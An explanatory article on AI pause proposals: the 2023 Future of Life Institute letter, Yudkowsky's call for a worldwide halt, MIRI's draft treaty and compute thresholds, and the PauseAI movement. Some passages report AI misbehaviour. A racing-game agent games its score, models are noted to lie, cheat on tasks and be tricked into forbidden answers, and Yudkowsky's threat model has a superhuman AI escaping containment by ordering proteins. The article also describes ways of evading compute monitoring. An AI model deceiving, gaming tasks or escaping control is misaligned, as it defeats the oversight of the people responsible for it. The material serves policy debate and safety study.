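# Pause AI: the 2023 open letter, the call to shut it all down, and the PauseAI protest movement

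## The open letter of March 2023 and what came of it

A pause in AI development is a halt to training AI systems above a stated level of power, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In May, a protest movement called PauseAI took up the demand. No general pause followed, and the debate over one has continued into late 2026.

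### GPT-4, training runs and the race between labs

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting how a passage continues. It could explain mathematics, write code and, in OpenAI's own tests, complete a simulated bar exam, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023). That made it a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI systems at the time.

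Developers produce such a model in a training run, a computation that can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. The run adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. For language models a common rule of thumb is

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

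where N is the number of parameters and D the number of word fragments in the training text. The six comes from about two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion word fragments, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI did not publish a figure for GPT-4. The research group Epoch AI has estimated about 2 × 10²⁵, some sixty times as much.

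Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, but they do not let developers predict what a model will do. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) illustrates it with a racing game. A program told to maximise its score may drive in circles collecting coins and never finish the course, because its programmers wanted it to win the race but specified only the score. The signatories worried about the same gap between instructions and intentions in systems with influence over real events.

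They also worried about speed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said "a race starts today" when he launched a ChatGPT-powered search engine, and Google's management had declared a "Code Red" and shortened its product reviews. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that the companies feared a winner-take-all contest and did not trust one another to slow down. A company in that position may want everyone to slow down but be unable to do so alone without falling behind. The institute argued in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that a public commitment by all labs would relieve the pressure on each.

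### What the institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls for a pause of at least six months. It also says developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, a condition that could take much longer to meet. The institute did not explain what should happen if six months passed and nobody was confident. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the most prominent scientist among the signatories, said at the press conference that "six months is not going to be enough".

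The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". Both conditions follow from the race between labs, since a lab has no reason to trust a halt it cannot check, and a large developer that stayed outside would take the lead. But Kahn (2023) noted in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, on the day the letter appeared, that it contains no method of verification. If the labs did not agree quickly, governments were to "step in and institute a moratorium", but the letter does not specify which governments or under what powers.

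Labs and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Any system built under the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This standard is very demanding. The OECD principles, which the letter cites as a precedent in a footnote, require only that AI systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk". Work on existing models could continue, with a new emphasis on making them more accurate, transparent and robust.

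Developers were also to work with policymakers on seven governance measures:

- regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
- provenance and watermarking systems, to tell real content from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm caused by AI
- public funding for technical safety research
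- well-resourced institutions to deal with economic and political disruption

The letter never defines "more powerful than GPT-4", although everything else in it depends on that phrase. In its FAQ on 31 March, the institute wrote that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could cover runs above some threshold. It gave no number. OpenAI was keeping the figure for GPT-4 secret, so a rival lab that wanted to comply would have had to guess the threshold.

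### Signatures, real and false

The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became public on 29 March, after the institute had approached experts privately and given journalists the text under embargo. Before the embargo lifted, someone shared the letter on social media, pranksters found the signature form, and the names of Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, appeared near the top of the list. The institute's Anthony Aguirre told Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, that both signatures "were fake" and that the institute had tightened its checks. Altman's name then reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule's appeared too. On the forum LessWrong, readers of *FLI open letter* noticed a signature from "Xi Jinping" with a misspelled title. Another false signature used the name of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who publicly opposed the letter, according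 to Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*. The institute stopped displaying new names while its vetting caught up, and said it had directly verified those at the top.

The confusion makes the early totals hard to interpret. Kahn reported more than 1,100 signatures at release. Two days later, the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023) reported over 30,000, and Struckman and Kupiec wrote of more than 50,000 within two months. Yet the published list stood at 27,565 on 5 May 2023, so the higher figures probably include unchecked signatures. The count on the institute's page had reached only 31,810 by August 2026, which means most of the signatures came in the first weeks.

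Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had advised the institute's staff on the text. The other signatories first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign. They included Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. The physicist John Hopfield and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who both won Nobel prizes the following year, also signed, as did Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded. The Decoder found three researchers from Google's DeepMind laboratory on the early list and nobody from OpenAI.

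### Why experts signed

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked signatories what they had meant by signing. They sent 143 emails, writing to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly all the early ones from their own university. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories. The sample is too small and self-selected to give percentages for the whole list, but it shows how much a signatory's intent could differ from the letter's text.

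Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe anybody who signed expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. A large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears, but the respondents agreed that AI companies were moving too fast and signed to make developers, regulators or the public notice. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was thinking of governments: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious".

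They worried mostly about near-term problems, such as convincing falsehoods, job losses, voice-cloning fraud, the concentration of power in a few firms, and the treatment of the low-paid workers who label data and moderate content. They disagreed widely about remedies. Perilli did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing. Vardi and the MIT researcher Phillip Isola raised the possibility of controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons, and James Koppel, a software researcher, thought that nobody could safely develop anything beyond GPT-4. The long list of names is therefore good evidence that experts were uneasy about the pace of AI, but much weaker evidence that they wanted this particular pause.

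### Critics and replies

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Its first footnote opens with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four objected to the letter in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, writing that the harms of AI "are real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds misplaces responsibility, which belongs "not with the artifacts but with their builders" (reproduced in Axbom 2023). They supported some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that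 cited their research*). Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

The institute replied in its FAQ that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive challenges". It listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers among its concerns and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act. The interviews partly support this, since many signatories shared the four critics' worries. But the reply does not fully answer the critics, who were objecting to where public attention goes. A halt to new training runs would also have changed nothing for workers labelling data for GPT-4.

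Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a related case in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. For each danger in the letter, they named a version that was already hurting people. The letter warned of floods of propaganda. They answered that distributing disinformation is harder than writing it, and that careless reliance on AI was the real problem. The news site CNET, for example, had drafted 77 financial articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41. They également replaced the letter's concern about the end of all jobs with the transfer of power from workers to companies, and its concern about losing control over civilisation with the risk that hackers could turn chatbots against their users.

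Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that a pause could contain the technology. Know-how was widespread, costs were falling, and a four-gigabyte model in the same class as GPT-3 already ran on a 2020 laptop. The institute could answer that it had asked for a halt only at the frontier, where its FAQ counted "a very small pool of actors". That is a fair answer for the largest training runs, but a weaker one to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that new capabilities now came from connecting models to other software, and no longer mainly from size. If so, a limit on training compute would miss many of the dangers described in the letter. They preferred product-safety and consumer-protection rules for each application.

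Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, and LeCun opposed any pause. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Ng (2023) argued that better models would help people in health care and education, and that a pause would delay those benefits for little gain. He also argued that competing labs would not stop voluntarily and that a government ban would be worse. In their joint conversation, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun accepted regulation of products but not of research. He thought it premature to plan for the safety of human-level AI, asking "how can you design safe jet engines if you haven't invented the airplane yet?" Ng spoke of a journey of thirty to fifty years, in which six months would hardly matter. Progress since then has been much faster than that remark implied, which weakens the argument from distance but does not affect the argument about enforcement.

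Ng and the institute also disagreed about the institute's precedent for a pause, the 1975 Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading biologists had asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. At Asilomar, in California, scientists and government experts then barred some experiments and set containment rules for others, and the research resumed. The institute credits those rules with later progress in biotechnology. Ng thought Asilomar had been right for its own case, because a virus could escape from a laboratory and infect people, but he saw no realistic way for an AI to do anything similar. Both sides accepted that science may sometimes pause, but they disagreed over whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Neither side mentioned that Berg was writing mostly to academic biologists, while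 the institute was writing to companies in a commercial race.

Altman's objection was narrower. At an event at MIT on 13 April, he said that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He denied an earlier version's claim that OpenAI was training GPT-5, saying "We are not and won't for some time." He agreed with parts of the letter, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023), and said that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4 before releasing it. He also thought the letter had left out the safety problems of what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. The company had just announced plugins that let the model take actions on a user's behalf. The institute's suggested compute threshold supplies some of the missing detail, but it would not cover plugins, which need no new training run of GPT-4's size. If OpenAI had no successor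 in training, the pause would have required little of the company that most people took to be its target.

Other objections were that rivals abroad would catch up, or that unused hardware would pile up during a pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards. These grew into a longer debate about whether a pause does more harm than good.

### The six months, and after

The labs did not pause. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) noted in an update that Google's newly merged DeepMind team was working on its next large model, Gemini. In September Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, a lab founded by former OpenAI researchers. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) concluded that the supposed pause had been "more like a firing gun". Musk's own conduct did not help the letter's cause.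 By mid-April there were reports that Musk had bought thousands of graphics processors for an AI project. Musk later admitted to never having expected the labs to comply, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had already accused Musk of wanting time to catch up. In July Musk announced a new AI company, xAI.

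The letter had more effect on what people were willing to say. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the institute, told Semafor that the key goal had been to make people "feel safe having the conversation" about slowing down (*Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*). Two months after the letter, Altman and others who had not signed it signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that the 22-word statement had hardly more nuance than the letter Altman had criticised. The statement also did not commit anyone to stop anything. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the organisers had lost the battle over the pause but had helped make deep fears about AI respectable.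 By then, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) had shifted the emphasis to legislation.

### What became of the seven measures

The record on the governance measures is better than the record on the pause, though uneven.

**Regulators.** The European Commission set up an AI Office in 2024 to apply the AI Act to general-purpose models. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tests models but cannot regulate their developers.

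**Oversight and tracking.** The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the estimate for GPT-4. In the United States, President Biden ordered developers in October 2023 to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026, Trump signed a different order, which provides for a "voluntary framework" that lets the government see top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System".

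The letter called for provenance and watermarking systems to help distinguish real from synthetic content and to track leaked models. The EU's AI Act serves the first purpose by requiring synthetic content to be marked in a machine-readable form, but this requirement does not help trace leaked models.

European law requires developers of the largest models to evaluate and test them, and a California law of September 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law requires an independent auditor to certify a frontier model before release, which is roughly what the signatories had in mind when they called for auditing and certification.

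The institute had backed a European directive on liability for AI, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. A revised directive on defective products, adopted in 2024, does cover software.

Britain committed an initial £100 million of public money in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. Amazon's investment in Anthropic alone was many times larger.

**Institutions for economic and political disruption.** None of the laws above creates one.

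It is unclear how much of this the letter caused. The Commission had already proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the letter was one of many pressures on governments in 2023.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a much shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence, which is dated 22 September on the institute's website. The statement concerns AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the idea has "strong public buy-in". By August 2026 the institute counted 134,015 signatories, about four times as many as the letter had.

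The 2023 letter called for a pause of a stated length, which anyone could have waited out. The statement has no end date, and it places the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. Its second condition is also a new kind of requirement, because the ban would remain until the public wanted superintelligence, even if scientists agreed that it was safe. The statement is milder in another respect. The letter would have stopped the next generation of models, whereas a developer can sign up to a ban on superintelligence and keep training larger systems, so long as it maintains that they are something less. Deciding which systems are covered was already difficult with the letter's "more powerful than GPT-4", and it is harder with superintelligence. GPT-4 existed, so a regulator could have measured other models against it. For superintelligence, a regulator would have to decide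 before the training run, without an example for comparison.

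## Yudkowsky's "shut it all down" and how a worldwide halt would be enforced

Yudkowsky answered the open letter in TIME on 29 March 2023, the day the letter became public. He wrote that a six-month pause would be better than none, but he wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, backed by military force if necessary. His demand rests on a few linked premises, and people who accept some of them often reject others.

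### The argument

Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI care about people. Developers train what he calls "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers" rather than writing a model's goals line by line, and they cannot tell from the numbers what the system will do in new circumstances. He expects such a system to pursue its own aims and to use the Earth's matter, including human bodies, to achieve them. He thinks humans would lose to it as surely as a ten-year-old would lose at chess to a leading computer program. Keeping the AI inside a computer would not help, he says, because it could email DNA sequences to laboratories that already make proteins to order.

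An obvious objection to Yudkowsky's argument is that today's models mostly do what users ask, and developers achieved this with the very methods he distrusts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that users can still trick leading models into giving forbidden answers, and that models sometimes lie or cheat on tasks despite their developers' best efforts. This is good evidence that control is unreliable, but weaker evidence that it must fail completely in a superhuman system, which nobody has yet been able to study. Some critics also doubt that a hostile AI would cause extinction, since a superintelligence could spare the Earth while giving up almost nothing. But it would have to care about people at least a little,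 and Yudkowsky denies that anyone can ensure even that.

His next premise is that the first serious failure would also be the last, because it would kill everyone who might have learned from it. Critics can reply that weaker systems will fail first, in ways people survive, and give developers plenty of practice. Yudkowsky answers that nobody can calculate where the dangerous level lies, and a lab might pass it without noticing. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compared this to driving towards a cliff in fog. Practice with weak systems also helps only if strong ones fail in similar ways.

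The field took more than sixty years to reach the AI of 2023, and Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe "could very reasonably take at least half that long". The thirty years are an analogy rather than a forecast, because the time needed to invent something is a poor guide to the time needed to make it safe. AI might also do much of the safety research itself, as OpenAI then planned. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because an AI weak enough to trust may be unable to solve the problem, and one strong enough to solve it may not be trustworthy. Their opponents believe that AIs between these extremes can do valuable research while humans still control them. Much of the disagreement over how long a halt should last depends on whether that middle range exists. Scher and colleagues are less definite than Yudkowsky about the time needed. They grant that five years might reduce the risk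 substantially, but want an agreement that could last for decades if necessary.

If all this is right, a partial halt will fail. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. Yudkowsky therefore allowed no exceptions for governments or armies. He considered one for AI trained only on problems in biology, but would have dropped it if it complicated matters. He proposed the policy because he thought survival required it, not because he thought governments would agree. He did not expect them to adopt it, and wrote in a note of 31 March that he expected everyone to die.

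His practical measures were:

- shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI, and all large training runs
- set a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use in training, and lower it as training methods improve
- track every GPU sold
- make immediate international agreements so that banned work cannot move abroad
- be prepared to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war

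### The dispute over airstrikes

The last measure caused the most controversy. Some readers thought Yudkowsky was recommending nuclear attacks. He denied this in the note of 31 March, writing that he supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He meant that states should bomb a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons, even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He thought they should also announce this in advance, because uncertainty about what would provoke a war can help cause one. He answered the charge that he was calling for violence by saying that all law rests on force and that lawful force differs from unlawful force.

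Defenders called the proposal ordinary treaty enforcement, stated more frankly than usual. A country that built biological weapons might also face military action after diplomacy and sanctions had failed. But most treaties bind only the states that sign them, and Yudkowsky's proposal would have allowed strikes on non-signatories too, which he accepted was "extraordinary".

Other critics, some of them seriously worried about AI, thought the policy rational only for someone almost certain of doom. One put the contrast starkly: it might make sense above a 99% chance of catastrophe, but was "absolutely insane" below 20%. A rough calculation helps to test this. Let *p* be the probability that a data centre causes human extinction, and *r* the share of that danger a strike would remove, since the builders might try again elsewhere. Let *q* be the probability that the strike starts a nuclear war,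 and *f* the fraction of humanity that such a war would kill. Counting only people now alive, the strike saves lives on average if

*p* × *r* > *q* × *f*

If *p* is 0.1 and *r* and *f* are both 0.5, the left side is 0.05. For a target that is a nuclear power, with *q* at 0.2, the right side is 0.1 and the strike does more harm than good. For a target without nuclear weapons, with *q* at 0.02, the right side is 0.01 and the strike does more good than harm. With *p* at 0.99, the strike does more good than harm in both cases. Near certainty is therefore not always necessary, but a great deal depends on whether the data centre's owner has nuclear weapons. Setting *p* at 0.1 also favours Yudkowsky's side. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%, and a single data centre would normally carry only part of that risk. Giving weight to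 future generations would strengthen the case for the strike, while the possibility of faulty intelligence would weaken it.

Yudkowsky cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent, and his defenders added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria. Neither attack started a war. Yudkowsky thought that without the Osirak bombing, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, although some historians argue that the bombing drove Iraq into a larger, secret programme. Scher and colleagues cite further cases, including the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In all these cases, the attacker had or was widely believed to have nuclear weapons and the target had none. There is no comparable precedent for bombing Russia or China, and a data centre in China is the most important case.

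### From the book to a draft treaty

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue at length that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone, and they call for an international ban on developing it. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to have more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring, and that publishing research into more powerful AI methods should be illegal.

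Miotti and Wasil had already drafted such a ban in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of MIRI argued that governments should build an "Off Switch", the capacity to halt dangerous AI work everywhere, for years if necessary. The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is much more detailed, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. The United States and China would form its Executive Council, which could later admit other states, and a technical body would run the agreement day to day.

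The core of the draft is a set of compute thresholds:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Permitted runs above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

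The ceiling of 10²⁴ is about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The draft is milder than the TIME article in that large data centres could stay open to run existing AI.

Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit follows from the thresholds. Running at half their theoretical speed, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. A small group could therefore do permitted training on its own chips, but a banned run would be impractically slow.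 Countries would have 120 days to find and register all larger clusters.

Limits on chips alone would leave developers free to find better methods. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training spread across many sites. Research on particular applications could continue. Each country would set its own penalties for researchers, severe enough to deter them. Scher and colleagues mention the fines and prison terms in America's Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent.

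The treaty's penalties for states begin with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware, such as the airstrike Yudkowsky described. The member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and could not use the attack to take territory. A country could leave the treaty after twelve months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even after leaving, it could be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence.

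### What inspectors could verify

Big data centres are hard to hide. An H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a site with 50,000 draws as much power as a town. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100, even though their limit is sixteen. To find those smaller clusters, they rely on sales records, compulsory reporting, police work and whistleblowers, to whom member states would offer asylum.

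New chips are easier to track. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, makes a machine essential to producing them. Scher estimated, speculatively, that about three factories produce the key component of nearly all AI chips, and inspectors could count what leaves those factories.

Inspectors would need to know what the chips are being used for as well as where they are. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could fit slow cables to hinder it. They could also measure power use and repeat a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. Ideally the chips would report how they are being used, but Scher conceded that current ones are not secure enough to withstand tampering by a determined government. It would also be much harder to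 check what a finished model is being used for than to check that nobody is training a new one. If existing models became good enough to do dangerous research, monitoring training would no longer be enough.

Banned research is the hardest thing to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff. Governments could interview many of them and track where they work, but a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach unnoticed. Scher called this part of the plan one of its weak points.

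The draft also has a political gap. A country could ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, could each block inspections of their own territory. They would then have to rely on spies to monitor each other.

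### The Compute Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI, proposes building more of the enforcement into the hardware through a "Compute Pause Button". A sealed module would count the operations each chip performs and stop the chip at a set limit. Under a related scheme, a chip would receive a budget of operations and need a new licence when it ran out, so an authority could pause training by refusing to renew the licence. A worldwide chip registry, identity checks on buyers of computing power, export controls and production limits would support these measures.

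This would need fewer inspectors than MIRI's draft, but much of the technology does not yet exist. The sealed modules need several years of research. Licensing through a chip's existing software could be ready within a year, though a well-equipped owner might bypass it. Developers could also split one large run into many small ones, each under the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that recent work at DeepMind has cut the connection speed needed to train across separate clusters by a factor of about a hundred. That weakens any scheme that relies on slow cables, including the one in MIRI's draft.

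The larger difference is that the Pause Button's mechanisms control chips and the people who use them, but do not stop anyone from inventing better training methods. Instead, an expert panel would lower the threshold whenever tests showed that developers could reach the same performance with less computation.

### Why the ceiling has to fall

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, reaching the same capability would take a sixth of the computation after one year and a thirty-sixth after two. A regulator who wanted to hold capability still would therefore have to cut the ceiling on training computation to a thirty-sixth of its original level within two years.

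Applied to MIRI's draft, this would lower the ceiling from 10²⁴ to about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP in two years. Sixteen H100s could complete a run of that size in about twenty days, compared with two years for a run at the original ceiling. After three years the ceiling would be about 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, below the level at which the draft requires any monitoring. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall too, although small clusters are already the hardest to find.

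The rate is uncertain. Scher and colleagues use an older figure of threefold a year, which makes the two-year cut ninefold. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, and warns that limits on computing power would probably become unworkable if one consumer GPU could train a dangerous model. Treaty proposals therefore often include regular revision. Miotti and Wasil, for example, proposed that member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

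Supporters of a halt can reply that the past rate would not continue under a ban. Researchers often need large experiments to learn whether a new method works at scale, and a ceiling on computing power would prevent them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests this idea on 36 innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, estimating how much computation each took to develop. Half would have been possible with only eight H100s. The paper concludes that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. The count does not show how much each innovation contributed, so the other half may have mattered more. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also finds that researchers could keep improving models if the total supply of computing power were frozen. The evidence favours MIRI's view that a lasting halt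 must restrict research, which is the part of a halt that inspectors are least able to check.

Without such restrictions, the limit in MIRI's draft would soon become ineffective. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only three times the limit. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, developers could train an equally capable model within the limit after about eight months, or after a year if it improved threefold. A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would also have fallen far below the 10²⁶ FLOP reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order.

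### How the halt would end

The TIME article did not explain what would allow training to resume. MIRI's draft suggests some conditions: a field of alignment research with years of success, agreement among experts that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to build more advanced systems.

Some critics who also want international control of AI think this is not a real exit plan. They would let developers build stronger models slowly under supervision, and use those models for safety research. They argue that a ban on most AI research would hold back the work that is supposed to end the halt. They also doubt that the agreement would last, and report that such regimes often broke down in their simulations. The draft includes a six-stage plan for reaching and eventually leaving the halt, but the last stage, the safe building of superintelligence,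 is only one sentence about putting the solutions into practice.

Defenders reply that the treaty would create a body able to relax the limits once developers had made a convincing case for safety, and that by then people will know far more about what such a case requires. This is a reasonable answer to the scientific question, but permanently relaxing the limits would require the consent of both the United States and China, so either could prolong the halt after the scientists were satisfied.

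## PauseAI, the protest movement

PauseAI exists to put public pressure on governments to agree to a treaty like MIRI's. Joep Meindertsma founded the group in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, after putting his job on hold because of his fears about AI. Its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. The group took its name from the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, and the institute is now its largest single funder, as Goldman reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

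### Organisation and money

Meindertsma now chairs the board of PauseAI Global, and Maxime Fournes runs it as chief executive. The global organization gives new national chapters their initial funding and coordinates protests across borders. It had 15 chapters by November 2025, according to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*, but very few staff. Its first full-time employee had joined only a year earlier and was about to leave.

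PauseAI UK, one of the most active chapters, cost about £100,000 a year to run in early 2026. The global organization had paid for all of it but could promise money only until the end of June, as the chapters were becoming separate legal entities that raise their own funds. At that time, about twenty British volunteers spent more than three hours a month on behind-the-scenes work, and perhaps a hundred came reliably to events.

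PauseAI US is a separate organisation with only informal links to other PauseAI groups. Its founder and director, Holly Elmore, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and used to work on wild animal welfare at a think tank.

### The written proposal

PauseAI (2024) set out its demands in a proposal dated 9 October 2024, and the same version was still on its website in May 2026. It wants a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would have to approve every deployment of a model and every training run above a certain size. PauseAI gives one billion parameters as an example. GPT-2 already had 1.5 billion in 2019, so the agency would have to license many routine runs at such a low threshold.

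Above a higher limit, nobody could train a general AI system at all unless its safety "can be guaranteed". The limit is meant to be GPT-4, and a model would exceed it by meeting any one of these tests:

- more than 10¹² parameters
- more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training
- expected capabilities beyond those of GPT-4

Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt. If alignment turned out to be impossible, the ban would be permanent. Even a safe superintelligence would need "strong democratic control", because PauseAI thinks it would be too powerful for any one company or country. PauseAI UK would also let any large enough group of countries veto the deployment of a superhuman system, so they could bargain for a share of its benefits.

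The limits are not very consistent with one another. The compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is ten times MIRI's ceiling but only half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so a company that repeated GPT-4's training run would break the rule. DeepSeek-V3 outperforms the original GPT-4 but falls below both numerical limits, with 671 billion parameters and less than a third of the permitted FLOP. Only the test of expected capabilities would have stopped it, and a regulator would have had to predict those capabilities before training began.

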